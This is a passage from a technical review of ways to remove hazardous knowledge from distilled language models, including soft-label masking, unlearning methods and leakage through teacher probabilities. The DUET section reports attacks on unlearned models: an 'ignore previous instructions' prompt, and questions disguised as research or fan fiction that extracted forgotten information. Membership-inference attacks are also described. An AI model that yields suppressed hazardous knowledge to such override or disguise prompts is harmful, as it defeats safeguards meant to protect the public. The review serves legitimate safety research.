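A token mask does not account for which tokens are likely to come later. Suppose the teacher begins with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. A hazardous token follows A with probability 0.9 and never follows B.

| Target | A | B | Hazard after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Token masking | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sequence conditioning | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0 |

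Token masking finds nothing to delete at the first position, so A stays at 0.5. The alternative is to ask what the teacher would write on the condition that the whole sequence contains no hazard. A safe sequence begins with A with a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and with B with a probability of 0.5. Together these make 0.55, so A's share is 0.05 divided by 0.55, or 0.09. In general, sequence conditioning multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the text after it stays safe:

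$$p(v \mid \text{no hazard}) = \frac{p_v\, s_v}{\sum_u p_u\, s_u}$$

Here $s_v$ is the probability that the teacher continues from $v$ without producing a hazardous token.

This difference also arises in constrained decoding, which forces a model to write valid code or data by masking invalid tokens. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes that exact conditioning has to weight each token by its chance of leading to a valid ending. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three random binary digits, exactly one of which must be a 1. Each of the three valid strings should have a probability of 1/3, but masking digit by digit gives the string 100 a probability of 1/2 and the strings 010 and 001 a probability of 1/4 each.

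According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), masking divides the probability of a surviving sequence by the share of probability kept at each step. In the example with A and B, the mask keeps a tenth of the probability after A, so the safe sequences that begin with A become ten times as likely. A student trained on these labels would begin the hazardous statement as often as the teacher does but finish it differently, whereas one trained with sequence conditioning would mostly avoid the subject.

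Either result could match an ignorant teacher, depending on how the developer filtered that teacher's data. Suppose 50 of 100 training passages begin with A, the other 50 begin with B, and 45 of the A passages contain the hazard. A document filter removes those 45, so a teacher that reproduced the remaining frequencies would give A a probability of 0.09. A filter that skips only the hazardous tokens keeps all 100 openings, which gives 0.5. A real ignorant teacher need not match either number, because it also generalizes from other text. Sequence conditioning also leaves a trace, because the drop from 0.5 to 0.09 shows that A can lead to something the developer removed.

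Sequence conditioning also takes a lot of compute. If a developer estimated $s_v$ for 20 candidate tokens by sampling ten 50-token continuations of each, the teacher would have to generate 10,000 tokens for a single position of training text. This might be practical for a few suspicious passages, but not for a whole pretraining run.

### Hard cases for a hazard set

Synonyms are the most obvious difficulty, and renormalizing raises the probability of any that the mask misses. If the teacher assigns probability 0.60 to a substance's usual name and 0.10 to an abbreviation, masking only the usual name raises the abbreviation to 0.25. The masked set also has to cover capitalized forms, misspellings and versions with a leading space, which are often separate tokens.

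Many names and most facts take up several tokens. If the vocabulary splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", the developer can mask "berra" after "Can", but the student will still learn that the answer starts with "Can". Masking "Can" works better, though it also removes any harmless continuation that starts with "Can". A laboratory procedure is even harder to mask, because its steps may be dangerous only in combination.

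Deleting a name also does not remove what the student knows about the person. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers about fictitious authors and skipped the loss on the authors' names. The model then used a name in only 4% of its answers, compared with 34% after normal fine-tuning, and wrote "she" or "he" instead. But it still answered 21% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28% after normal fine-tuning and 3.5% before fine-tuning. Penalizing the names gave a similar result.

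When the masked token is a quantity, the preserved ratios can reveal it. Suppose the correct temperature for a process is 37 degrees, and the teacher gives 0.60 to "37" and 0.10 each to "36" and "38". Masking "37" raises each of its neighbours to 0.25, so the student still learns the value to within a degree. To prevent this, the developer would have to mask a wide range of numbers or skip the position.

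A mask written for English does not block the same fact in the teacher's other languages. Translating the list of masked terms helps with names, but a word that is one token in English may be several in Russian or Thai, so the developer would have to work out the masked positions again for each language. Vasilev and colleagues tested their targets only in English.

Some words are hazardous only in some contexts. Rathi and Radford give the example of "virus", which can be a term from virology or computer security. A fixed list would have to mask the word everywhere or nowhere, so the hazard set has to vary by position.

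### Deciding what belongs in the set

Human experts can define the hazard and check samples, but they can't label trillions of positions, so a classifier has to label most of them. Rathi and Radford's token-level data filter shows how a developer might build one. They began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states into many separate features. Language models described these features and picked out about 600 that were about medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and stood next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule catches whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" as well as the keyword.

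They then used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute, combining a model that reads from left to right with one that reads from right to left. It scored 0.89 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are medical with the share of medical tokens that are flagged. Giving every token in a sentence or document the same label worked only slightly less well, which is useful for hazards where token-level labels are scarce.

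Masking soft labels requires classifying candidate tokens that may never appear in the text. In "The capital of Australia is a planned city", for example, "Canberra" is a candidate after "is", but the words after "a" don't show what would have followed "Canberra". The classifier could read only the preceding text and the candidate token, without any later context. Or the teacher could write a continuation for the classifier to read, which would take some of the computation that sequence conditioning requires. To save computing time, a developer might check only the 20 or so most probable candidates at each position, but rarer ones would then go through unchecked.

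When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold to flag more tokens helped, but it also removed more harmless text. The best threshold for a mask depends partly on the loss. Wang and colleagues could skip sentences that were only possibly toxic, but penalizing them did slight damage to the model, so they applied the penalty only where the classifier was nearly certain. Even then, the penalized model was worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.9, compared with 17.1 after skipping. These results favour skipping or exclusion when the classifier is unreliable.

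Over-masking would also distort the rest of the student's training. Anshumann and colleagues found that keeping only the teacher's top 300 tokens turned the student's gradient 30 degrees away from that of full distillation, and keeping only the top 12 turned it 58 degrees. They cut tokens at every position, but a hazard mask changes only the flagged positions, so the harm to general ability should depend mainly on how many positions the classifier flags.

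Rathi and Radford wanted to remove text that improves medical ability, but they trained their classifier to recognize medical knowledge. The two overlap but are not identical, because a model can gain medical ability from tokens that do not mention medicine. Even with an accurate classifier, a mask chosen by topic would leave those tokens in the soft labels.

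## Replacing the teacher's distribution with an estimate of an ignorant teacher's

A mask deletes the teacher's hazardous answer but keeps the rest of its prediction, so the student learns the teacher's second choice. A developer could instead estimate the whole distribution that an ignorant teacher would produce and train the student on that. In the two-data-centre example, a good estimate would raise Z to about 0.90 and give Y the same small probability as any other town.

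In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. For each token in the books, they estimated what a model that had never read them would have predicted. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model gave nearly all its probability to "Ron" and "Hermione", so lowering the probability of the correct token alone would not have been enough.

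Estimating an ignorant teacher's distribution avoids the need to train such a teacher. But every method starts from a teacher that has the hazardous knowledge and relies on an assumption about how to separate that knowledge from everything else.

### Averaging over counterfactual contexts

One method changes the teacher's input so that its prediction doesn't reveal the fact. To get a soft label for "The capital of Australia is", the developer gives the teacher "The capital of Peru is" and records the prediction, which will mostly be Lima. Repeating this with many countries and averaging the predictions spreads the probability across many capitals and leaves almost none on Canberra. The estimate is crude because a teacher that had never learned Australia's capital would still have learned that Lima is in Peru, and so would give Lima little probability.

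Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive terms from passages of the Harry Potter books, each with one generic substitute, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They then ran the model they were fine-tuning on the translated text and used its predictions as labels for the original text. When a passage had already named Harry and he then introduced himself, the label gave his name as Jon. To avoid such errors, they left repeated occurrences of a term out of the loss.

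Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, developed a more systematic version for forgetting a person. Their example is the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. For the context "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in", they swap in another person's name and instruct the model to use what it knows about that person. They then move any probability on the substitute's name back to Wattenbach's, so that the student doesn't change the subject halfway through a passage. The target is the average over $N$ substitutes, normally 20:

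$$\hat p_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_v^{(i)}$$

Here $p_v^{(i)}$ is the probability of token $v$ with substitute $i$, after the original name is restored. Other names in the passage stay the same, so the model should still learn from it that the town of Rantzau is in Holstein.

After training on these labels, a Llama 2 model answered more than 90% of questions about the forgotten people by indicating that the information was unavailable. The training text consisted only of those people's Wikipedia pages, which contained no such replies. Liu and colleagues explain that averaging flattens the distribution until no answer stands out, and replies such as "I don't know" then emerge.

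That behaviour is useful, but an ignorant teacher would not always show it. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, labels from a single substitute brought the model closer to a retrained one than averaged labels did, because the retrained model's predictions were more sharply peaked. The 2023 method did worse than both, and a statistical test could still distinguish its model from the retrained one.

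Averaging also requires the name to come before the fact. In "Germany is the birth country of", the developer has no name to replace, and the teacher can still answer "Wattenbach". Liu and colleagues note that this order is rare on Wikipedia pages, where most sentences start with the person's name. It may be common in technical manuals.

A more serious problem is that hazardous knowledge may also apply to the substitute. If a developer replaced a dangerous bacterium with a harmless relative, the average would lose facts specific to the dangerous one. But a growing or processing technique that works for both would appear in every counterfactual context and survive the averaging. Eldan and Russinovich expected their method to have trouble with non-fiction for the related reason that textbooks contain fewer distinctive names and more general ideas.

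### Subtracting what a more knowledgeable model adds

A developer can also compare two predictions that differ mainly in how much hazardous knowledge went into them. Let $u_v$ be the probability of token $v$ from the more knowledgeable source and $f_v$ the probability from the less knowledgeable one. The corrected target is

$$\hat p_v = \frac{p_v\,(f_v/u_v)^{\alpha}}{\sum_w p_w\,(f_w/u_w)^{\alpha}}$$

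where $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. This is the same as adding $\alpha(\log f_v - \log u_v)$ to each of the teacher's logits. A token loses probability if the more knowledgeable source favours it, and keeps its standing if the two sources agree.

Eldan and Russinovich used the teacher itself as the less knowledgeable source. For the other, they trained a copy of it further on the books, until it continued "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing in the prompt mentioned Harry Potter. They subtracted only the increases:

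$$z_v^{\text{generic}} = z_v - \alpha \max(0,\; z_v^{\text{copy}} - z_v)$$

with $\alpha = 5$. This fails where the teacher is already almost certain, because further training can't raise the right answer much and there is little to subtract. It can also backfire. If the teacher prefers "Ron" and the copy prefers "Hermione", the formula lowers "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" further ahead. On its own, the subtraction had no effect on prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are".

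They therefore combined it with the translated text, and trained the model on the single most probable token of each estimate instead of the full soft label. After about one GPU-hour of training, a score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007 on 300 prompts, and standard benchmarks changed little. Some traces remained. For example, the model still listed Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools.

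Later tests were less favourable. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues gave the released model four-choice questions about Harry Potter. The model answered 58.6% correctly, compared with 66.4% before unlearning and 25% for guessing, so it kept about four fifths of its advantage over chance. They note that *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion.

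Gandikota and colleagues' own method, ELM, gets both predictions from one model. It runs the model on each passage twice, once after a prompt that attributes the passage to a bioweapons expert, which gives $u$, and once after a prompt that attributes it to a novice, which gives $f$. ELM then trains small additions to the model's early layers so that the model's predictions match the corrected distribution on hazardous text and the original distribution on other text.

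On WMDP's biology questions, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 32.1% for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For Zephyr-7B, it fell from 64.4% to 29.7%, while general knowledge accuracy fell from 58.5% to 56.6%. When random targets replaced the corrected ones, Zephyr still scored 57.9% on biology, which is good evidence that the estimate caused the larger drop, rather than disruption of the model alone.

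Still, a prompt changes which writer the model imitates but doesn't remove its knowledge. If experts and novices are equally likely to write a dangerous word, the ratio is 1 and the word keeps its probability. The corrected text could also be nonsense. When asked about alphaviruses, one model suggested that they were "alpha dominant". A student trained from scratch would learn such errors as well as the gaps in knowledge.

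*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) trains a separate assistant model as the more knowledgeable source. The assistant learns to remember the unwanted documents and to give every token equal probability on all other text. The developer then subtracts the assistant's logits from the original model's. This assumes that the assistant is uninformative on harmless text, because any ordinary language skill it retains would be subtracted too.

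It is hard to tell from these unlearning experiments how much of the knowledge remained in the targets. Eldan and Russinovich, Liu and colleagues, and Gandikota and colleagues each trained the model that already held the knowledge, so any knowledge that survived could have come from its starting weights instead of the targets.

### Correcting a large teacher with two small models

The two sources can also be small models, one trained with the hazardous text and one without. *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) uses the difference between them to estimate how retraining on filtered data would change a much larger model.

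In the data-centre example, suppose both small models make less precise predictions than the teacher, and each spreads its probability evenly over the towns it has no information about.

| Distribution | Y | Z | The other 99 towns together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, $p$ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Small unfiltered model, $u$ | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Small filtered model, $f$ | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.396 |
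| Corrected, α = 1 | 0.007 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Corrected, α = 1.5 | 0.0007 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Ignorant teacher | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.099 |

With α = 1, Y gets 0.45 × 0.004 / 0.30 = 0.006, Z gets 0.45 × 0.60 / 0.40 = 0.675, and the other towns together get 0.10 × 0.396 / 0.30 = 0.132. These add up to 0.813, and dividing each by that total gives the fourth row.

Y has almost vanished, but it is still 4.5 times as likely as any other unknown town. The teacher gave Y about 445 times the probability of such a town, while the small unfiltered model gave it only 99 times, so the correction was too weak. With α = 1.5 it is too strong, and Y becomes less than half as likely as its neighbours. Either way, anyone inspecting the target could pick out Y. A value of about 1.33 would hide it, but the right value depends on how much better the teacher predicts each fact than the small model does, and the developer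 has to choose one value for millions of facts.

The correction fails completely for a fact that only the large model has learned. Both small models give Y the same probability, so the ratio is 1 and the teacher's preference for Y passes into the target. This is worrying because small models probably miss the rarest and most difficult parts of dangerous knowledge.

Merchant and Levy avoided most of this gap by fine-tuning their small models, of 1 to 1.3 billion parameters, directly on the benchmark text. Results were best with α at about 1.5, and over a broad range of settings a test of over- and under-unlearning could not distinguish the corrected model from a retrained one. Increasing the size of the small models improved results further. They also tried simple word-count models that use only the two preceding tokens. These worked for some questions that closely resembled the training text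 but failed almost entirely on TOFU, which requires more understanding.

They also distilled the corrected distribution back into the large model. The distilled model kept most of the improvement, and on TOFU it leaked no more than a retrained model under repeated sampling. This is close to sanitization, except that the student began with the weights of the model that held the knowledge.

Running two 1-billion-parameter models alongside a 70-billion-parameter teacher adds only about 3% to the computation. The small models can come from a different model family from the teacher, because the developer can match their tokens to the teacher's by spelling. For biothreat knowledge, the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released would be a natural choice.

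A variant of the method deletes the tokens on which the small models disagree most, about 20 per position in the best setting. A developer could use this variant to choose a hazard set for masking automatically, but would still have to deal with the problems of renormalizing.

Correcting too strongly can do harm even if nobody inspects the targets. Merchant and Levy describe a model that should forget the 2008 financial crisis so that an analyst can test a trading strategy on earlier data. If people at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, an overcorrected model would give a lower figure, making the test misleading. In image generation, setting α = 5 cut the share of pictures that showed a forgotten dog breed from 97% to 1%, but a judge model picked those pictures over uncorrected ones only 31% of the time.

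Two other methods estimate this distribution without small models. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) calculates how much each training example contributed to an output and subtracts the contributions of the removed examples. This assumes that contributions add up, which may not hold if several documents state the same fact and any one of them would have taught it alone. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) moves a fine-tuned model's weights back towards their values before fine-tuning, refits the model to the retained data, and distils an estimate based on the resulting change. It needs weights from before the model learned the unwanted material, and a developer would rarely have useful ones if the hazardous material was spread through the pretraining data.

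### Editing gender bias out of soft labels

The closest precedent for training a separate student on edited soft labels comes from research on gender bias. Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, distilled GPT-2 small into a student with half as many layers. For each training passage, they made a second version with the gendered words swapped, so that "She works as a" became "He works as a". They ran the teacher on both versions and combined its two predictions into one soft label.

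They measured the result by having the student continue thousands of sentences about professions. For each group of professions, they counted the continuations that were recognizably male or female and divided the smaller count by the larger. The average of these ratios is the equitability score, which is 1 when the counts are equal. The teacher scored 0.561. In the table, $p$ is the prediction for the original passage and $p'$ the prediction for the swapped one.

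| Training for the student | Soft label before rescaling | Equitability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | $p$ | 0.492 |
| Geometric mean | $\sqrt{p\,p'}$ | 0.499 |
| Maximum | $\max(p, p')$ | 0.565 |
| Arithmetic mean | $(p+p')/2$ | 0.576 |
| Swap | $p'$ | 0.587 |
| Swapped passages added to the text, labels unedited | $p$ | 0.748 |
| Swapped passages added, arithmetic mean | $(p+p')/2$ | 0.892 |
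| Swapped passages added, maximum | $\max(p, p')$ | 0.901 |

Editing the labels alone helped only a little because the student also trained on the original text, which carried the same bias. A developer who sanitizes soft labels has usually filtered the text already, so the last three rows are the better comparison. The student scored 0.748 with balanced text and unedited labels, and about 0.90 when the labels were also edited, so the unedited labels had undone a good part of the benefit of balancing the text.

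The choice of formula would matter more for hazardous knowledge. Combining the two contexts makes sense in the bias experiment because both are legitimate, but with a hazard, the prediction from the original context contains the secret. If the teacher gives Canberra 0.70 after "The capital of Australia is" and 0.0001 after another country, the maximum gives 0.70, the arithmetic mean 0.35, and the geometric mean about 0.008. Only the swap discards the original prediction entirely, as Liu and colleagues do.

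Only the student's writing improved. Gupta and colleagues ran three tests for gender associations in the student's hidden states, and the student with the best equitability score showed stronger associations than the ordinary student on all three. When they used the models to classify biographies by profession, the gap in accuracy between men and women stayed at about 10 percentage points. They had left out a loss that matches the teacher's hidden states because they saw no easy way to correct the bias in them.

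Delobelle and Berendt (2022), in *Fair Distillation*, used a simpler rule. Their teachers were BERT-type models, which fill in missing words. Wherever a teacher gave "he" and "she" different probabilities, they replaced both with the average. The students started from random weights to avoid inheriting bias through initialization.

The results were mixed. On one English measure, where zero means no bias, the teacher scored 1.16, a student from ordinary distillation −0.27 and the student with edited labels −0.16, so distillation alone accounted for nearly all the change. On the same measure in Dutch, the edited student scored 1.14, no better than its teacher's 1.13. But on a different Dutch measure, the average lead of "he" over "she" in the model's ranking of words fell from 7.5 places to 4.0. Delobelle and Berendt's explanation is that the rule corrects the overall preference for "he", while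 the student can still learn links to particular professions from the unedited text. The English student also did worse on some tasks, particularly judging whether sentences were grammatical.

A rule like this could hide one item in a known list. In the data-centre example, averaging Y with the 99 unknown towns would give each of them 0.0055, and nobody could tell which one had been special. But Z would stay at 0.45 instead of rising to 0.90, so the target would still reveal that the company has a second site. The rule also works only for single-token words.

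A student may turn out less clean than its teacher, even when the teacher is well corrected. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) trained image and text classifiers to ignore misleading cues and then distilled them. The students generally relied on those cues more than their teachers did, particularly when the students were much smaller. This finding may not carry over from classifiers to facts in language models, but it is a reason to test the student as well as the edited labels.

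### Instructing the teacher to act ignorant

The easiest way to estimate an ignorant teacher's distribution is to prompt the teacher to behave as if it lacked the knowledge. Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, instructed a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters to answer as if it had never known about Harry Potter. The student was the same model without the instruction. It learned to match the teacher's logits for the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens at the start of each answer, using just 100 questions about the books and 100 on other subjects.

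On 500 test questions, the student's score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 40.0 to 6.0, close to the instructed teacher's 4.5, and its general knowledge did not change. The same method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 29.4%. Distillation also made the behaviour harder to reverse. When a user told the models to ignore previous instructions, the teacher's score rose to 37.6, while the student's rose only to 7.3.

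Zhong and colleagues had less success with other teachers. One had unlearned the books through gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly. In this case, the training had also ruined the model's general ability.

| Teacher | Overlap with correct answers | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.0 | 61.5 |
| One instruction | 6.0 | 61.5 |
| Gradient ascent, copied on all questions | 19.5 | 54.5 |
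| Gradient ascent, copied only on Harry Potter questions | 20.3 | 57.6 |
| Mixture of gradient ascent, another unlearned model and an instruction | 10.3 | 45.4 |
| Mixture of three differently worded instructions | 9.8 | 60.1 |

When the teacher was damaged, the student trained to copy it was damaged too. Having the student copy the teacher only on the questions to be forgotten limited the damage but did not improve forgetting. Mixing three instructions worked less well than using one, probably because the teacher refused differently under each one, and averaging its outputs gave the student no clear target.

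An instructed teacher refuses, though, which is different from being ignorant. After training, the student's most probable first tokens on Harry Potter questions included "None" and "Unfortunately", and for WMDP the teacher was explicitly instructed to refuse. Such targets suit a chatbot but would be strange in ordinary pretraining text, where an ignorant teacher would continue the sentence with a plausible guess and an instructed one might break off to apologize. A student trained on those targets would also learn which topics the developer wanted to hide.

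The refusals were not fully reliable either. When Zhong and colleagues disguised the questions as academic research or fan fiction and asked each one ten times, the student revealed information it was meant to forget at a rate of 36%. Its weights had held that information from the start, so this experiment can't show how much of it the teacher's logits would have passed to a new model.

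## What the remaining probabilities reveal about removed knowledge

Masks and estimated distributions change the soft labels only at positions a classifier flags. The other labels still come from a teacher that has the hazardous knowledge. If those labels reflect that knowledge, a student might recover a removed fact without training on an example of it.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) ran an experiment of this kind in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the paper that introduced distillation. They trained a large network to recognize handwritten digits and used its soft labels to train a smaller student network, leaving every image of a 3 out of the student's training data. The student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its mistakes came from its bias for 3, a constant added to that digit's logit for every image. The bias was too low because the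 student had never trained on an image whose correct answer was 3. Raising it by 3.5 brought the total to 996, or 98.6%. This result is slightly optimistic because Hinton and colleagues chose 3.5 to give the best result on the test set.

They also trained a student only on 7s and 8s. When tested on all ten digits, it misclassified 47.3% of the images, and 13.2% after a similar correction to its biases for 7 and 8.

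The student learned what makes an image look like a 3 from the small probabilities for 3 in thousands of labels for other digits. For one handwritten 2, the teacher might give 3 a probability of one in a million and 7 a probability of one in a billion, while for a differently drawn 2 it might reverse the two. Raising the temperature makes these differences large enough to learn from. At a temperature of 20, which Hinton and colleagues used in a related run, the first image's probabilities for 3 and 7 would be about 50% and 35% as large as its probability for 2.

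The bias correction also shows that a small adjustment can bring out knowledge a student seems to lack, which is a good reason to test students with relearning attacks as well as questions.

### Recovering random labels

A 3 shares its curves with other digits, so a student can partly work out what a 3 looks like from those digits. To rule this out, Behrens and Zdeborová used random labels in *Dataset distillation for memorized data*. Their teachers could get the labels right only by memorizing them, and each student saw soft labels for only some of the examples.

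In one small experiment, the examples were points on a plane, each randomly assigned to one of 20 classes, and each student saw 60% of the points. A student trained only on the correct classes labelled about 6% of the other points correctly, roughly what guessing would achieve. A student trained on soft labels got about 66% of them right.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to memorize 6,000 sequences of three random numbers. Each sequence belonged to one of 1,000 classes, again chosen at random. The students had the same architecture and trained on the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

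| Share of the sequences the student saw | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

At the 20% level, the student had seen only about one sequence per class, yet it correctly classified about a thousand sequences it had never seen. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. No setting that Behrens and Zdeborová tried with GPT-2 recovered all of the unseen sequences. The teacher and student both started from pretrained GPT-2 weights, which may have made the transfer easier.

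In another experiment, soft labels passed on a teacher's memorized answers without teaching the students the general rule. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, which makes 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the teacher on 30% of them and stopped after it had memorized the answers but before it had learned the rule. Students trained on the teacher's soft labels for enough of these questions, at a temperature of 10, correctly answered all the others it had memorized. On questions outside the teacher's training set, they did no better than the teacher.

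### Solving for the teacher's weights

The simplest case shows how this is possible. Suppose a linear model sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in an input $x$ by a weight and adds up the results to get a logit. A positive logit means the first class and a negative logit means the second. If $p$ is the probability of the first class at temperature $T$, anyone who has the soft label can calculate the logit:

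$$T \log \frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x$$

This is a linear equation in the teacher's weights $w$, and with enough such equations the student can solve for them.

If a teacher with two weights gives the input (1, 0) a logit of 2 and the input (0, 1) a logit of −3, its weights must be 2 and −3. The student can then calculate that the teacher would give (2, 1) a logit of 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 and put it in the first class, even without a label for that input. If the student had only the correct classes for the first two inputs, it could infer only that the first weight is positive and the second negative, which isn't enough to classify (2, 1).

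In general, the student needs $d$ independent labels. If the teacher memorized $n$ examples and the student sees a share $\rho$ of them, it can recover everything when

$$\rho n \ge d$$

With 1,600 weights and a student that sees 80% of the examples, this requires 2,000 examples. In the experiments, recovery of the unseen 20% reached 99% at almost exactly that number. But a linear teacher can memorize only about $2d$ random labels, so the student can fully recover a perfectly memorized set only if it sees at least half of it. With fewer labels, the student may still do somewhat better than guessing.

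Having more classes makes recovery easier relative to how much the teacher can memorize. Each label contains a probability for every class, so as the number of classes increases, the number of labels the student needs stays roughly proportional to $d$, while the number of examples the teacher can memorize grows. This is troubling for language models, whose vocabularies give them more than 100,000 classes.

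Networks with a hidden layer behaved less smoothly. When the student had too few labels, it seemed to store them one by one, and some information about the unseen examples leaked. In this range, it fitted its training data about as well as a student whose labels had been swapped between examples of the same class. With enough labels, its accuracy on seen and unseen examples jumped together to 100% partway through training, because it had learned to match the teacher on all inputs. As the number of labels approached the amount needed for this jump, accuracy on unseen examples fell. A developer who measured leakage in a small trial might therefore underestimate it at full scale, although GPT-2 never made such a jump.

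Temperature affects how much of this information the student learns. At very low temperatures, the label is nearly 1 for the teacher's top class and nearly 0 for the others, so it provides little information beyond the class itself. In the addition task, students trained at a temperature of 0.1 performed the same whichever teacher they had. Very high temperatures make all the probabilities nearly equal, which also removes the useful signal. Leakage peaked in between, at temperatures of about 10 or 20. But a moderate temperature doesn't remove information from a precisely stored label, because anyone who knows the temperature can undo its effect with the formula above.

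### Deleting a class from the labels

One result in the same study favours masking. Behrens and Zdeborová used a network with 100 classes and a student that saw 70% of the memorized examples. When they removed all of one class's inputs from the student's training set, the student still classified many unseen members of that class correctly, much as Hinton's student recognized 3s. In another run, they kept those inputs but set the class's entry to zero in the labels of all other classes. Accuracy on unseen members of that class then fell sharply, while accuracy on the other classes stayed close to normal.

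Deleting the smallest entries also reduced leakage. When the student would otherwise have matched the teacher completely, removing even one of the 100 entries from each label prevented a complete match. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that storing only the top K entries may therefore block this kind of recovery. Random sampling like that used for Gemma 3 would be less protective because it preserves small probabilities on average.

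Neither result shows that the information is gone from the labels. Both experiments set entries in the targets to zero but kept those classes in the loss, which trains the student towards zero on them. At a temperature of 20, an ordinary entry in a 100-class label is around 0.01, and changing it to zero trains the student to give that class a very low logit. The student may therefore have learned to avoid the deleted class, just as Hinton's student had too low a bias for 3. Raising the bias afterwards would be an easy check. The zeros among the smallest entries may similarly have misled the student about the teacher's logits, even though the other 99 entries were correct.

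Deleting one class from every label has a sound basis in the linear case, where each class has its own output unit with its own weights. If the developer removes the class's entry from all the labels and rescales the other entries, the student has no equation for the deleted class's weights. Even with the exact weights for the other 99 classes, it would have no direct way to recognize the missing one. At best it could guess by elimination when none of the others fitted.

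A language model has no output unit dedicated to a single fact. It uses the unit for the token "Canberra" to predict text about the city's weather, university and football teams, as well as its status as Australia's capital. That status also affects the probabilities of other tokens, such as "parliament" after "Canberra is the home of Australia's". To copy the experiment, a developer would have to delete "Canberra" from every label in the corpus, including harmless uses, and the probability of "parliament" would still reflect the fact.

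If the developer masks "Canberra" only where the classifier flags it, the token's probability remains in all the other labels. For example, it might still be high after "The prime minister flew back to". A student would learn the capital from these labels, just as a student learned the digit 3 from the labels on 2s and 8s.

### Traces of single training examples

Random labels are artificial, but natural data can leave similar traces. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) studied membership inference, the task of telling whether a particular example was in a model's training set. They asked whether an attacker could do this using only a teacher's predictions on other images.

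Predictions on ten other images were enough to tell, with 73% accuracy, whether a teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot. Guessing would give 50%. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others had similar red colours, and a teacher that had trained on the parrot gave them a slightly higher probability of being birds. Most of the signal was in the logit for the removed example's class, on a small number of images. Masking "bird" on those images would probably hide it, but a classifier that detects parrots would be unlikely to flag them.

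The attack is demanding and extracts very little. Jagielski and colleagues trained 4,000 models, some with a given example and some without, to learn which predictions would differ. The attacker gets only an uncertain answer to a single yes-or-no question and can't reconstruct the parrot image. More importantly, they found that distillation made the average example harder to detect, but for one example in twenty in the same set of images, the attack on the student was less than 8 percentage points weaker than the attack on the teacher. The average leak could therefore be low even if a few facts leak almost completely.

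*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested six distillation methods on language models. The teacher received 5,500 private instructions with answers, and the students trained on a separate 5,500. Membership inference against the students worked to some extent with every method. The students also reproduced 11.35% of the private answers the teacher had memorized. That figure probably overstates leakage, because it counts every match, including answers the student could have produced without this teacher. Matches were more common for classification and for questions about a supplied passage, where the possible answers are limited.

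A developer may also miss a leak by testing the wrong text. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) examined on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on text it has written itself, as in DeepSeek-V4. The teacher had access to private records during this training. How well the student predicted the reference answers often gave little sign of which records the teacher had used, but new text written by the student revealed some of them.

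### Evidence that little leaks

The strongest opposing evidence comes from Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million passages of web text, then distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same passages. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

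The student memorized 706 passages, compared with about 1,700 for a model of the same size trained without a teacher. Borkar and colleagues then removed those 706 passages from the distillation set and trained a new student from the same teacher. The teacher had memorized at least 676 of them, so its labels for the remaining data could in principle have carried traces of them. The new student memorized only four passages, none of which were among the 706 removed.

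Even direct training on the teacher's soft labels transferred few of its memorized passages. The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the model trained without a teacher had not, and this student picked up only 18 of them. A small student can't match a large teacher's confidence on difficult text, and soft labels let it make a less certain prediction. Training on the teacher's generated text transferred 50 of these passages, so soft labels were safer in this experiment. In another model family, Qwen-3, passages that only the teacher had memorized made up 27% of what the student memorized, compared with under 3% for the main student.

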